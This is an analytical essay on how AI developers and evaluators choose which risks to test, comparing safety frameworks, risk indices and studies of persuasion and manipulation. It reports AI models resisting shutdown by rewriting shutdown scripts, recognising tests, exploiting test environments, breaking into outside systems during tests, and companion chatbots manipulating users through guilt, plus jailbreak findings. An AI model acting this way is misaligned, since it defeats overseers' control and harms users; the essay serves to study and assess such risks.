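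Cyber offence, which Anthropic doesn't treat as a core threat model, is the most surprising omission. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. OpenAI does rate its models on cybersecurity. According to the ratings thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models reach Critical, their most severe rating, for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, and Astra also reaches High for AI self-improvement.

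Cyber ability does affect Anthropic's rating for misalignment when a model attacks somebody of its own accord. Anthropic raised that rating from "very low" to "low" partly because its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. If a criminal used the same ability, the attack would fall outside all three threat models unless it contributed to one of the harms they describe.

Anthropic similarly leaves labour-market disruption to its other publications. Its analysis of automated R&D concentrates on shifts of power within or between nations and on humans losing control. One commenter under the misalignment post points out that the evidence is still relevant to jobs, because a model that could replace Anthropic's technical staff could replace many other workers. On Anthropic's test of how well a model substitutes for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for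 Mythos 5. The test covers one unusual workplace, so we can't infer from it how many jobs are at risk, but it does give Anthropic evidence about a harm that it doesn't assess here.

The report also assesses misalignment risk only from models as they stood on 15 July 2026, a month before publication. thezvi would have liked a projection for future models, but he accepts that such a long document has to stop somewhere.

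### Tests without thresholds

OpenAI tests many harms outside its tracked categories. Its GPT-6 Astra card has results on self-harm, violence, mental health, hallucination and requests that combine text with images. For users under 18, the card covers six categories, including eating disorders, emotional reliance and sexual content. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI built these tests from difficult conversations, and it warns against reading the results as estimates of how often the problems occur in ordinary use.

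OpenAI says it runs such tests to make sure the model meets its "safety bar". But the High and Critical levels in its framework apply only to the tracked categories. If a model became much more likely to encourage emotional reliance in teenagers, a reader could see that in the card, but OpenAI has published no level at which it promises to hold back the release.

The UK institute goes further into effects on society, and for these it often studies people instead of models. In its survey of 2,028 UK participants, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day. It also followed an online community devoted to AI companions, where posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly average during one service outage. Many of the people posting described anxiety, disrupted sleep or other symptoms of withdrawal. The institute rightly presents these findings as early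 signs. The survey measures use, which many people find helpful, and those who post about an outage are probably among the most attached users.

The institute also looked at critical infrastructure, another subject missing from most lists. It classified over 1,000 public connections between AI agents and financial tools by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let agents take actions such as transferring assets. The institute could not check whether the connections worked as advertised, and it did not estimate the level of risk from this trend.

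A domain's place on the list seems to affect how strong developers make its safeguards. The institute found models much easier to jailbreak for harmful requests outside biology, the area where companies have added the most monitoring. Within biology, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break those of another released six months later. The institute points out that safeguards are also easier to build where a dangerous request has few innocent uses, so attention isn't the only explanation. Even so, these results are some evidence that risks outside the usual priorities get weaker protection as well as less testing.

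### When the list changes

Publishers change which risks they cover from one edition to the next. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. In February 2026 it covered five, dropping biological and chemical risks and collusion. A reader of the second edition can't tell whether those risks had grown or shrunk. Biological risk was still important, as Concordia's monitoring recorded a sharp rise in it over the year to autumn 2025.

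Concordia, by contrast, has expanded the set of domains it covers. The first report from its monitoring platform, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its DeepSeek assessment of November 2026 added harmful manipulation.

Adding or dropping a domain can create a false trend in an average risk score. Suppose a publisher scores four domains at 20, 30, 40 and 50, where higher means more dangerous, and reports the average of 35. The next year it adds manipulation, which scores 10. The average falls to 30 even though no risk has changed. Reporting each domain's score separately avoids this problem, but the new domain still has no earlier score to compare against. In its DeepSeek assessment, Concordia solved this by also testing the model's predecessor, so it had a comparison for manipulation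 from the start.

Publishers also change how they name and define domains. Anthropic called its first threat model "Sabotage" in its February 2026 report and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. It also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. A model could therefore have met the old threshold but not the new one, which a reader comparing only the two verdicts would miss.

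OpenAI makes similar changes to its tests, and warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change. It dropped two tests of prompt injection from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. It also updated some of the alignment tests less than three weeks after publishing the card, and put Astra's new results in an appendix. Replacing saturated tests is sensible, but the old and new scores don't form a single series unless OpenAI runs both tests on the same models. It did retest earlier models for many of the comparisons in the card.

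### How Concordia's risk index works

For its quarterly monitoring, Concordia gives models a capability score and a safety score in each domain. The capability score measures how well a model does on dangerous or dual-use tasks, and the safety score measures behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Concordia combines the two into a risk index, so a model with strong dangerous abilities and weak safety ranks as riskier than a model with only one of these problems.

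A simplified index shows what this can hide. The index calculates risk as capability × (1 − safety/100), with both scores out of 100. A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 has a risk of 80 × 0.10 = 8, and a model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 80 has the same risk, since 40 × 0.20 = 8. If a jailbreak takes 50 points off each model's safety score, the risk rises to 80 × 0.60 = 48 for the more capable model but only 40 × 0.70 = 28 for the weaker one. Two models with the same index can therefore pose quite different dangers under a determined attack, so the separate scores are worth reading.

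The first monitoring report found that the highest index recorded so far had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This running maximum can only rise or stay level. It is a fair way to track the most dangerous model available, but it doesn't show what happened to models in general. In the same report, the GPT and Claude families stayed at a low level of risk, while the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models in cyber offence, biology and chemistry rose early and then declined. The UK institute's charts also show the best result so far, so they can't show a decline either.

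Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, on the plausible grounds that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. The 50% rise in that domain therefore partly reflects how models behave on an honesty benchmark, and it doesn't show that people are 50% more likely to lose control of an AI system.

### The DeepSeek assessment

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek therefore had less control over the text than Anthropic had over METR's review of its misalignment section. But Concordia, unlike METR, was paid, and an evaluator that hopes for further commissions may still feel some pressure.

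The evaluators tested the model for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They compared it with its predecessor and three competitors: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the tests with and without additional guardrails, and attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapt to its responses.

In all five domains, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and it avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, though still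 clearly less often than the other models.

The results on safeguards were more concerning. Adaptive jailbreaks lowered the model's safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the domain. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

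Concordia concludes that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in deployment, which depends on how people run the model. With guardrails, the model did as well as comparable open-weight models or better, but anyone who downloads its parameters can run it without guardrails. Concordia used black-box testing, in which evaluators send inputs to the model and study its outputs without changing its parameters. An attacker can change the parameters of an open-weight model, and the UK institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Even the results without guardrails may therefore understate how readily an altered version would help with an attack.

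The evaluators advise particular care with the shutdown result because they often saw signs that the model knew it was being tested, both on that benchmark and on another that tests for misalignment in agents. A model that recognises an artificial shutdown scenario might behave better than usual, or might treat it as a puzzle and resist more readily, so 40% could be too high or too low. The gap between 40% and 12% is better evidence that the guardrails have some effect, provided the model recognised the scenario about as often in both conditions.

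The model also sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. The evaluators found few exact shortcuts, but thought the behaviour deserved continued attention. It can distort a capability score, since a model that looks up an answer hasn't shown that it could work it out.

### Whether other documents fill the gaps

A developer can reasonably argue that no single document has to cover everything, and Anthropic has a good case for this on cybercrime. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes real misuse of Anthropic's models between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of attackers' work. Those cases are better evidence of what criminals do than tests on a practice network would be.

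But they record only the misuse that Anthropic detected, so they can't show what a newer model would make possible or how much misuse went unnoticed. Cybercrime can also appear in several other documents even if Anthropic never treats it as a separate threat when judging the remaining risk in its risk reports.

Its answer on jobs has the same weakness. Anthropic points to its economics research team, its policy proposals and the Anthropic Economic Index, which regularly publishes data on how people use AI. This information is useful, and labour economists may be better placed than model testers to study the question. But collecting usage data after release doesn't commit the company to act if a new model looks likely to displace large numbers of workers.

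In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined coverage of bias, privacy, environmental costs, labour practices and other social impacts in 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations from after release. They also interviewed developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including bias and environmental impact, it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and more rigorously.

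So the reply largely holds for bias. Outsiders can question a released model and compare its answers, and Gray Swan lists bias among its risk areas, although most publishers in the table don't. The mapping of public benchmarks described earlier also fits this, since it found far more questions on bias than on dangerous weapons abilities.

Questioning a model can't reveal harms that leave no trace in its answers. An outsider can't learn this way how much electricity its training used, where the data came from, or how a contractor treated the people who labelled disturbing content. Only the developer can report these things with authority, and the interviews suggest that developers give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators ask for them. The newest risk reports also cover these subjects least, so when a developer leaves them out, there is usually no other document to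 consult.

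## How developers and evaluators decide what to test

Developers use rules they wrote themselves to choose most of the subjects of their risk reports. Some publish these rules in enough detail that a reader can predict whether the company will test for a given harm. Others publish little more than the list of subjects they chose.

### The rules at four developers

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decides what to test by asking whether a model capability creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures in every major deployment and prepares safeguards for. The current tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

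Meta first names catastrophic outcomes, then maps the chains of events that could produce them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). Meta publishes much the same inclusion criteria as OpenAI, which credits Meta's framework as one of its sources.

Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", for CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Stelling and colleagues found almost no explanation of why the company leaves out other domains.

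Anthropic relies more on judgement, as when it chose a few salient catastrophic risks for its February 2026 report. It has also used a simple rule, committing to write a sabotage report on every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to rely solely on its other assessments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the risk reports but points out that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

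OpenAI's criteria for deciding which harms to track appear to have stayed the same through 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and build an approach that goes beyond it. But the changes it described concern isolation, monitoring and alignment during training, which affect how OpenAI contains a model, not which harms it tracks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds safety reviews at each stage of development but also offers no new criteria.

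OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. It is also unclear who now applies the criteria. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

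### Two harms under OpenAI's criteria

Nearly every developer lists biological weapons as a risk to test for, while almost none list gradual emotional dependence on chatbots. The two risks differ under OpenAI's criteria for deciding what to test.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. For biological weapons, a novice with basic technical training could use a model's help to solve laboratory problems that would otherwise have stopped him, then release a known pathogen. For emotional dependence, a lonely person could talk to a chatbot for hours a day, withdraw from friends and have nobody else to turn to in a crisis. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users' suicides. These are allegations about individual deaths, but they give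 the emotional dependence pathway enough real-world support to make it plausible.

Severity is harder to establish. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A contagious pathogen could clearly cause that much harm, but emotional dependence could do so only if separate cases count together. If a chatbot had 500 million users and dependence gravely injured one in 100,000, 5,000 people would be injured. OpenAI doesn't say in its framework whether it would add those cases up. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must arise from a single incident, so 5,000 separate cases would not qualify.

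A risk counts as measurable only if capability tests closely track its potential for severe harm. Biologists can write questions about laboratory work and compare a model's answers with those of experts. Emotional dependence develops over months, so a test of single conversations can only detect warning signs, such as a chatbot that discourages a user from seeing friends. Dependence is also barely a capability. People may grow more attached to a warm, agreeable model than to a more capable one, in which case a capability test would measure the wrong thing.

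An outcome is "net new" if nobody could have brought it about with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible for a new kind of actor, or at a new scale or cost. A novice using AI to make a biological weapon would therefore qualify, although states and experts could already make them. An AI companion that talks to millions of people at any hour for almost nothing would arguably qualify too, even though people formed attachments to simpler chatbots before 2021.

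The last criterion does the most to exclude emotional dependence. It requires that the severe harm be felt at once, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. An epidemic may take weeks to become visible, but it meets the criterion because nobody can recall the pathogen. Dependence grows slowly, and in principle the developer can retrain the model and the user can get help. Suicide is irreversible, but the process that leads to it usually leaves time to intervene. The criterion therefore depends on somebody watching slow harms closely enough to step in.

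OpenAI doesn't apply its five criteria equally strictly to every risk. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in capabilities could have severe consequences, which it describes as hard to predict. The worry is reasonable, but the causal pathway to thousands of deaths is much vaguer than it is for a pathogen. Someone who thinks the pathway from emotional dependence to severe harm is too vague could object to tracking self-improvement for the same reason. OpenAI's choice of risks depends at least as much on which scenarios it finds credible as on the wording of the criteria.

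### From a scenario to a test

After choosing a domain such as biological weapons, a developer uses threat modelling to work out what to test. The developer specifies who might cause the harm, what steps they would take, and at which steps a model would make a difference.

One of Meta's examples, which Stelling and colleagues reproduce, begins with an outcome in which an attacker automates the entire compromise of a large company's network to reach a goal such as a ransom. Every system is patched, and multi-factor authentication is switched on. Meta then lists capabilities that would enable this attack. A tester could build a practice network with the same defences and record how far the model gets.

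For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the process into the stages of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts write tests for these stages, on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether a model can use tools directly, for example to order materials online. For its automated tests, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score that would suggest a model has reached High or Critical capability. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then weighs the scores with other evidence.

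A model's help matters much more at some stages than at others. Suppose a novice's chances of completing five successive stages are 90%, 50%, 10%, 30% and 50%, each given success at the stage before. The chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.7%. A model that raises the first stage to 100% increases this chance by only a ninth, while one that raises the third stage from 10% to 50% multiplies it by five, to about 3.4%. Testers with a good threat model would therefore put most of their effort into the third stage and would not worry much about a high score on questions about the first.

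A poor threat model leads evaluators to test the wrong things. Attackers may also find a route that avoids the difficult stage, which a test of that stage would miss. Readers can rarely judge how likely this is, because Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers they studied published probability or severity scores for its scenarios. None clearly committed to revising its scenarios in light of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In May 2026, OpenAI said it estimates severity and probability for CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but the risk tiers it published contain no such figures.

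Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) starts its chapter on CBRN weapons with threat modelling, then covers the assessment of capability levels, further tests, outside testing and a check for deliberate underperformance. This order lets a reader compare the tests with the scenario they are meant to represent.

### Cost, experts, secrecy and rivals

Developers may not test even a well-specified scenario, most commonly because of cost. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model covered by its framework, and it can repeat them cheaply as releases become more frequent. It reserves "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and long sessions with outside experts, for cases where the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. If the automated test results stay below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so a danger that only an expensive study could reveal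 might go unnoticed.

The supply of experts also limits testing. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a tracked capability only if it decides that a deployment warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". It also prioritizes biology over chemistry because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses biological results as indicators for the combined category. A model's rating for "biological and chemical" risk may therefore be much weaker evidence about chemistry than the label implies.

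Developers can leave a catastrophic risk off their tracked list when secrecy prevents anyone from measuring it in public. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories in 2025 because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and it could not fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. These are sensible reasons to expect less uplift from a chatbot, but they also show that developers don't choose which risks to track by severity alone.

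Cohere, a Canadian developer, goes further and excludes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it considers the methods for studying them immature. But those methods will mature only if somebody does the research. OpenAI at least keeps a list of "research categories", including nuclear weapons, self-replication and sandbagging. These don't have to meet its five criteria, but OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better measurements for them.

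Developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI took its criteria partly from Meta and the format of its internal reports from Anthropic. When several companies adopt a domain, the others can no longer plausibly call it untestable. Google DeepMind now covers manipulation, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for it alongside CBRN weapons, cyber operations, advanced autonomy and loss of control. But imitation can also keep lists short. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a common standards body whose tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and agentic risks such as attempts to get around safeguards, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The body would update the tests every quarter, but it might be hard to add a harm that no leading company tracks.

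Competition affects safeguards more directly. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

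Outside evaluators choose what to test under similar constraints, and they also need access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes bringing in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Access to a company's internal systems is especially valuable for studying these subjects. OpenAI had also prioritised them since the summer, so the programme is more likely to deepen existing coverage than to widen it.

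### How well developers explain their choices

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% on a criterion means the company doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means its commitment meets the highest possible standard. The median score was 16% on risk identification, which covers choosing known risks, searching for new ones and threat modelling. These scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, Microsoft and Naver to 32% for OpenAI.

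Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four risk domains, drawn mostly from the same small set. Most didn't explain why they had left others out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. Stelling and colleagues criticize OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria without showing how the excluded risks fail to meet them. This is fair for persuasion, where OpenAI does little more than assert that the risk doesn't meet its criteria, but OpenAI does give specific reasons for excluding nuclear weapons.

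Companies scored somewhat better on threat modelling, with Meta at 41% and xAI at 31%. They scored worst on searching for unknown risks, where every company was at or near zero.

These percentages measure written commitments against a deliberately demanding standard, so they don't mean that a typical company identifies 16% of its risks. A company may do careful work that it never promised in public, or break the promises it made. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI assessed a framework that it had helped G42 write.

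The study is also dated. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind is probably no longer the only company that covers all four of the domains the study looked for, given Microsoft's new thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is the nearest thing to a successor to the SaferAI study. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The index's section on safety frameworks has the same four headings as the SaferAI study, including risk identification, but the experts gave one grade for the whole section, so there is no 2026 figure to compare with the 16%. Anthropic received B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C−, xAI D, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai D−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index does record that Google DeepMind had added misalignment and internal deployment to its framework,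 as well as manipulation, and that Meta had published more detail on risk identification and threat modelling.

The institute grades actual testing separately, which partly fills the gap that Stelling and colleagues left. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received C+ for risk assessment. Meta received D+ despite having the best score for threat modelling in the SaferAI study, so describing a scenario well evidently doesn't guarantee good tests.

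### The case for a short list

Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others were worried. The disagreement is partly about whether a safety framework should focus on a few extreme dangers.

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. The principle is hard to dispute, but applying it requires probabilities as well as death tolls. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, so a gradual harm that reliably killed 500 people a year would be worse by that measure. One can still give priority to the catastrophe because a society may never recover from it, but this is a value judgement, and developers have not published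 the numbers that would show how much is lost by making it.

Defenders of a short list also argue that specialists and computing power are limited, so each new domain leaves less for the others. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing that it monitors, but this doesn't show that a longer list makes testing worse. The virologist who designs a biological test isn't the person who would study emotional dependence, so the two domains mostly share a budget and managers' attention. Google DeepMind covers manipulation and still received the same grade for risk assessment as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against a severe trade-off, because the grade covers many things.

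The remaining premise is that a framework needs clear triggers, because a tracked category can stop a release and a company can't sensibly stop a release over a harm it can't measure. I find this a persuasive reason to demand good measurements, but short lists have not so far produced clear triggers. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

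The strongest objection to leaving harms off OpenAI's tracked list is that the company already tests for several of them, including emotional reliance among teenagers. Leaving them off saves little testing and mainly spares the company from promising to act on the results. A defender could reply that a promise tied to a poor measurement would hold back safe models and let dangerous ones through. That would justify waiting for a better test, but the company would still need a plan to build one.

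### Risks without an owner

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, makes the opposing case in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He rewrote the preprint from a draft written with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

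Maynard argues that four filters determine which risks a company includes when it writes its own list: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The first two have direct support, since OpenAI names both among its criteria. The evidence for competitive cost is weaker. OpenAI's clause about rivals shows that competition can influence safeguards, but a company is unlikely to announce that it dropped a risk because tracking it was expensive.

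He then argues that a risk that fails the filters may still matter a great deal to society. Of his premises, this one is the most important to his conclusion and has the least evidence. Nobody has measured the total harm from emotional dependence or manipulation well enough to compare it with the risks that developers track. Lawsuits and surveys are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish that the harm is large.

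Maynard's account of what happens to an excluded risk is better documented. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, it still had usage policies and investigators, but no longer had published thresholds for it or a response it had committed to in advance. He calls such risks "orphans". Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company's attention to them is growing or fading.

He also points out that companies can describe these risks well when the law requires it. He uses the term "safety differential" for the difference between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document supports his argument because it covers manipulation again, although he finds little sign that the danger had suddenly grown. OpenAI had therefore chosen to leave manipulation off the list, rather than failed to notice the risk.

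The best objection to his argument comes from the same document. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation there, but calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Listing the risk did not produce a mature test for it. A long list could even do harm if readers took every heading as evidence of serious work. An "orphan" risk may also be studied elsewhere, as bias is by outside researchers.

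Still, this objection applies to listing a risk and then neglecting it, which Maynard does not want. OpenAI's research categories already offer a middle course. They require no release threshold, but they commit the company to developing threat models, improving its measurements and, where feasible, publishing summaries of its findings. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category when it could not test for them properly. It could add emotional dependence on the same terms, provided it was willing to count many separate injuries as one severe harm.

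## Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework. The two companies disagreed about whether a safety framework should cover influence over people. They also used different terms for the danger, and a test of persuasion can give quite different results from a test of manipulation.

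### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, gives unusually explicit definitions. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the reasons hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation bypasses that examination, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

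Akbulut and colleagues count all manipulation as harmful because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the decision turns out well. They call this "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs when the manipulation works and leaves the person with a belief or course of action against their interests.

Suppose a council uses a chatbot to win support for a bus lane that will shorten journeys but remove forty parking spaces. The chatbot mentions only the shorter journeys because they are more likely to win people over. Everything it says is true. If it discloses that it works for the council, people can allow for the bias, and this is ordinary advocacy. If it poses as a neutral adviser, it hides its goal and so falls short of rational persuasion, though no single sentence would look manipulative.

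Suppose the chatbot gives a false figure for the time saved. This is deception only if it is deliberate, though a mistake would leave people with the same false belief. Testers can count false claims in a transcript, but they have to infer intent.

A companion chatbot can manipulate someone without arguing about facts. When a user tries to say goodnight, it might reply, "I thought you cared about me." The reply uses guilt to change what she does, not her opinion on a public question. If she stays, the harm may come only after many such evenings, and a survey of her opinions before and after one conversation would miss it.

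What testers measure therefore depends on the definition. Someone testing persuasion would count the bus-lane chatbot as successful whenever it changed a mind, even if its figures were false. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The companion's reply is an appeal to guilt. A selective but accurate argument fits none of the eight, nor does an invented statistic by itself. One tester could correctly report a lot of persuasion and another very little manipulation from the same transcripts.

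### Two companies, two decisions

OpenAI originally tracked four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It later removed persuasion, explaining that the category did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on content provenance (recording where a picture or other content came from) and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. It also bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates covert influence operations.

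thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a research category. He had considered its inclusion one of the strengths of the original framework, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

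OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation again in its May 2026 compliance framework, which favors monitoring after release. But the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 still don't include manipulation among the tracked categories.

Google DeepMind (2025) presented its new threshold as part of an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts", according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. That wording doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as substantial. Akbulut and colleagues argue for testing because harm that is slight for each person may be large across a society, which directly answers OpenAI's point about severity.

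Google DeepMind has kept its manipulation threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, groups harmful manipulation with CBRN weapons and cyber offence as misuse risks. The company published results on manipulation with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 and described the methods in more detail in March 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory at that point. OpenAI also calls its approach exploratory, but only Google DeepMind has both a threshold and published human trials.

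### Trials against human persuaders

Evaluators study persuasion and manipulation in three main ways. They run trials to see whether people change their minds or behavior, they check whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion, and they have one model try to persuade another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, tested AI against people with a proven talent for persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published the study in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

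In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

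The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement compared with the control group, and how much more the AI raised it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
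|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's 4.1-point lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within a single experiment. On the same basis, it had led uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

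Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. That figure compares group averages, so it is weak evidence about how any one person responds. The restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so it is hard to tell whether the drop in claims caused the AI to lose its lead.

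Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false. A persuasion score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that persuades with accurate claims from one that persuades with false ones.

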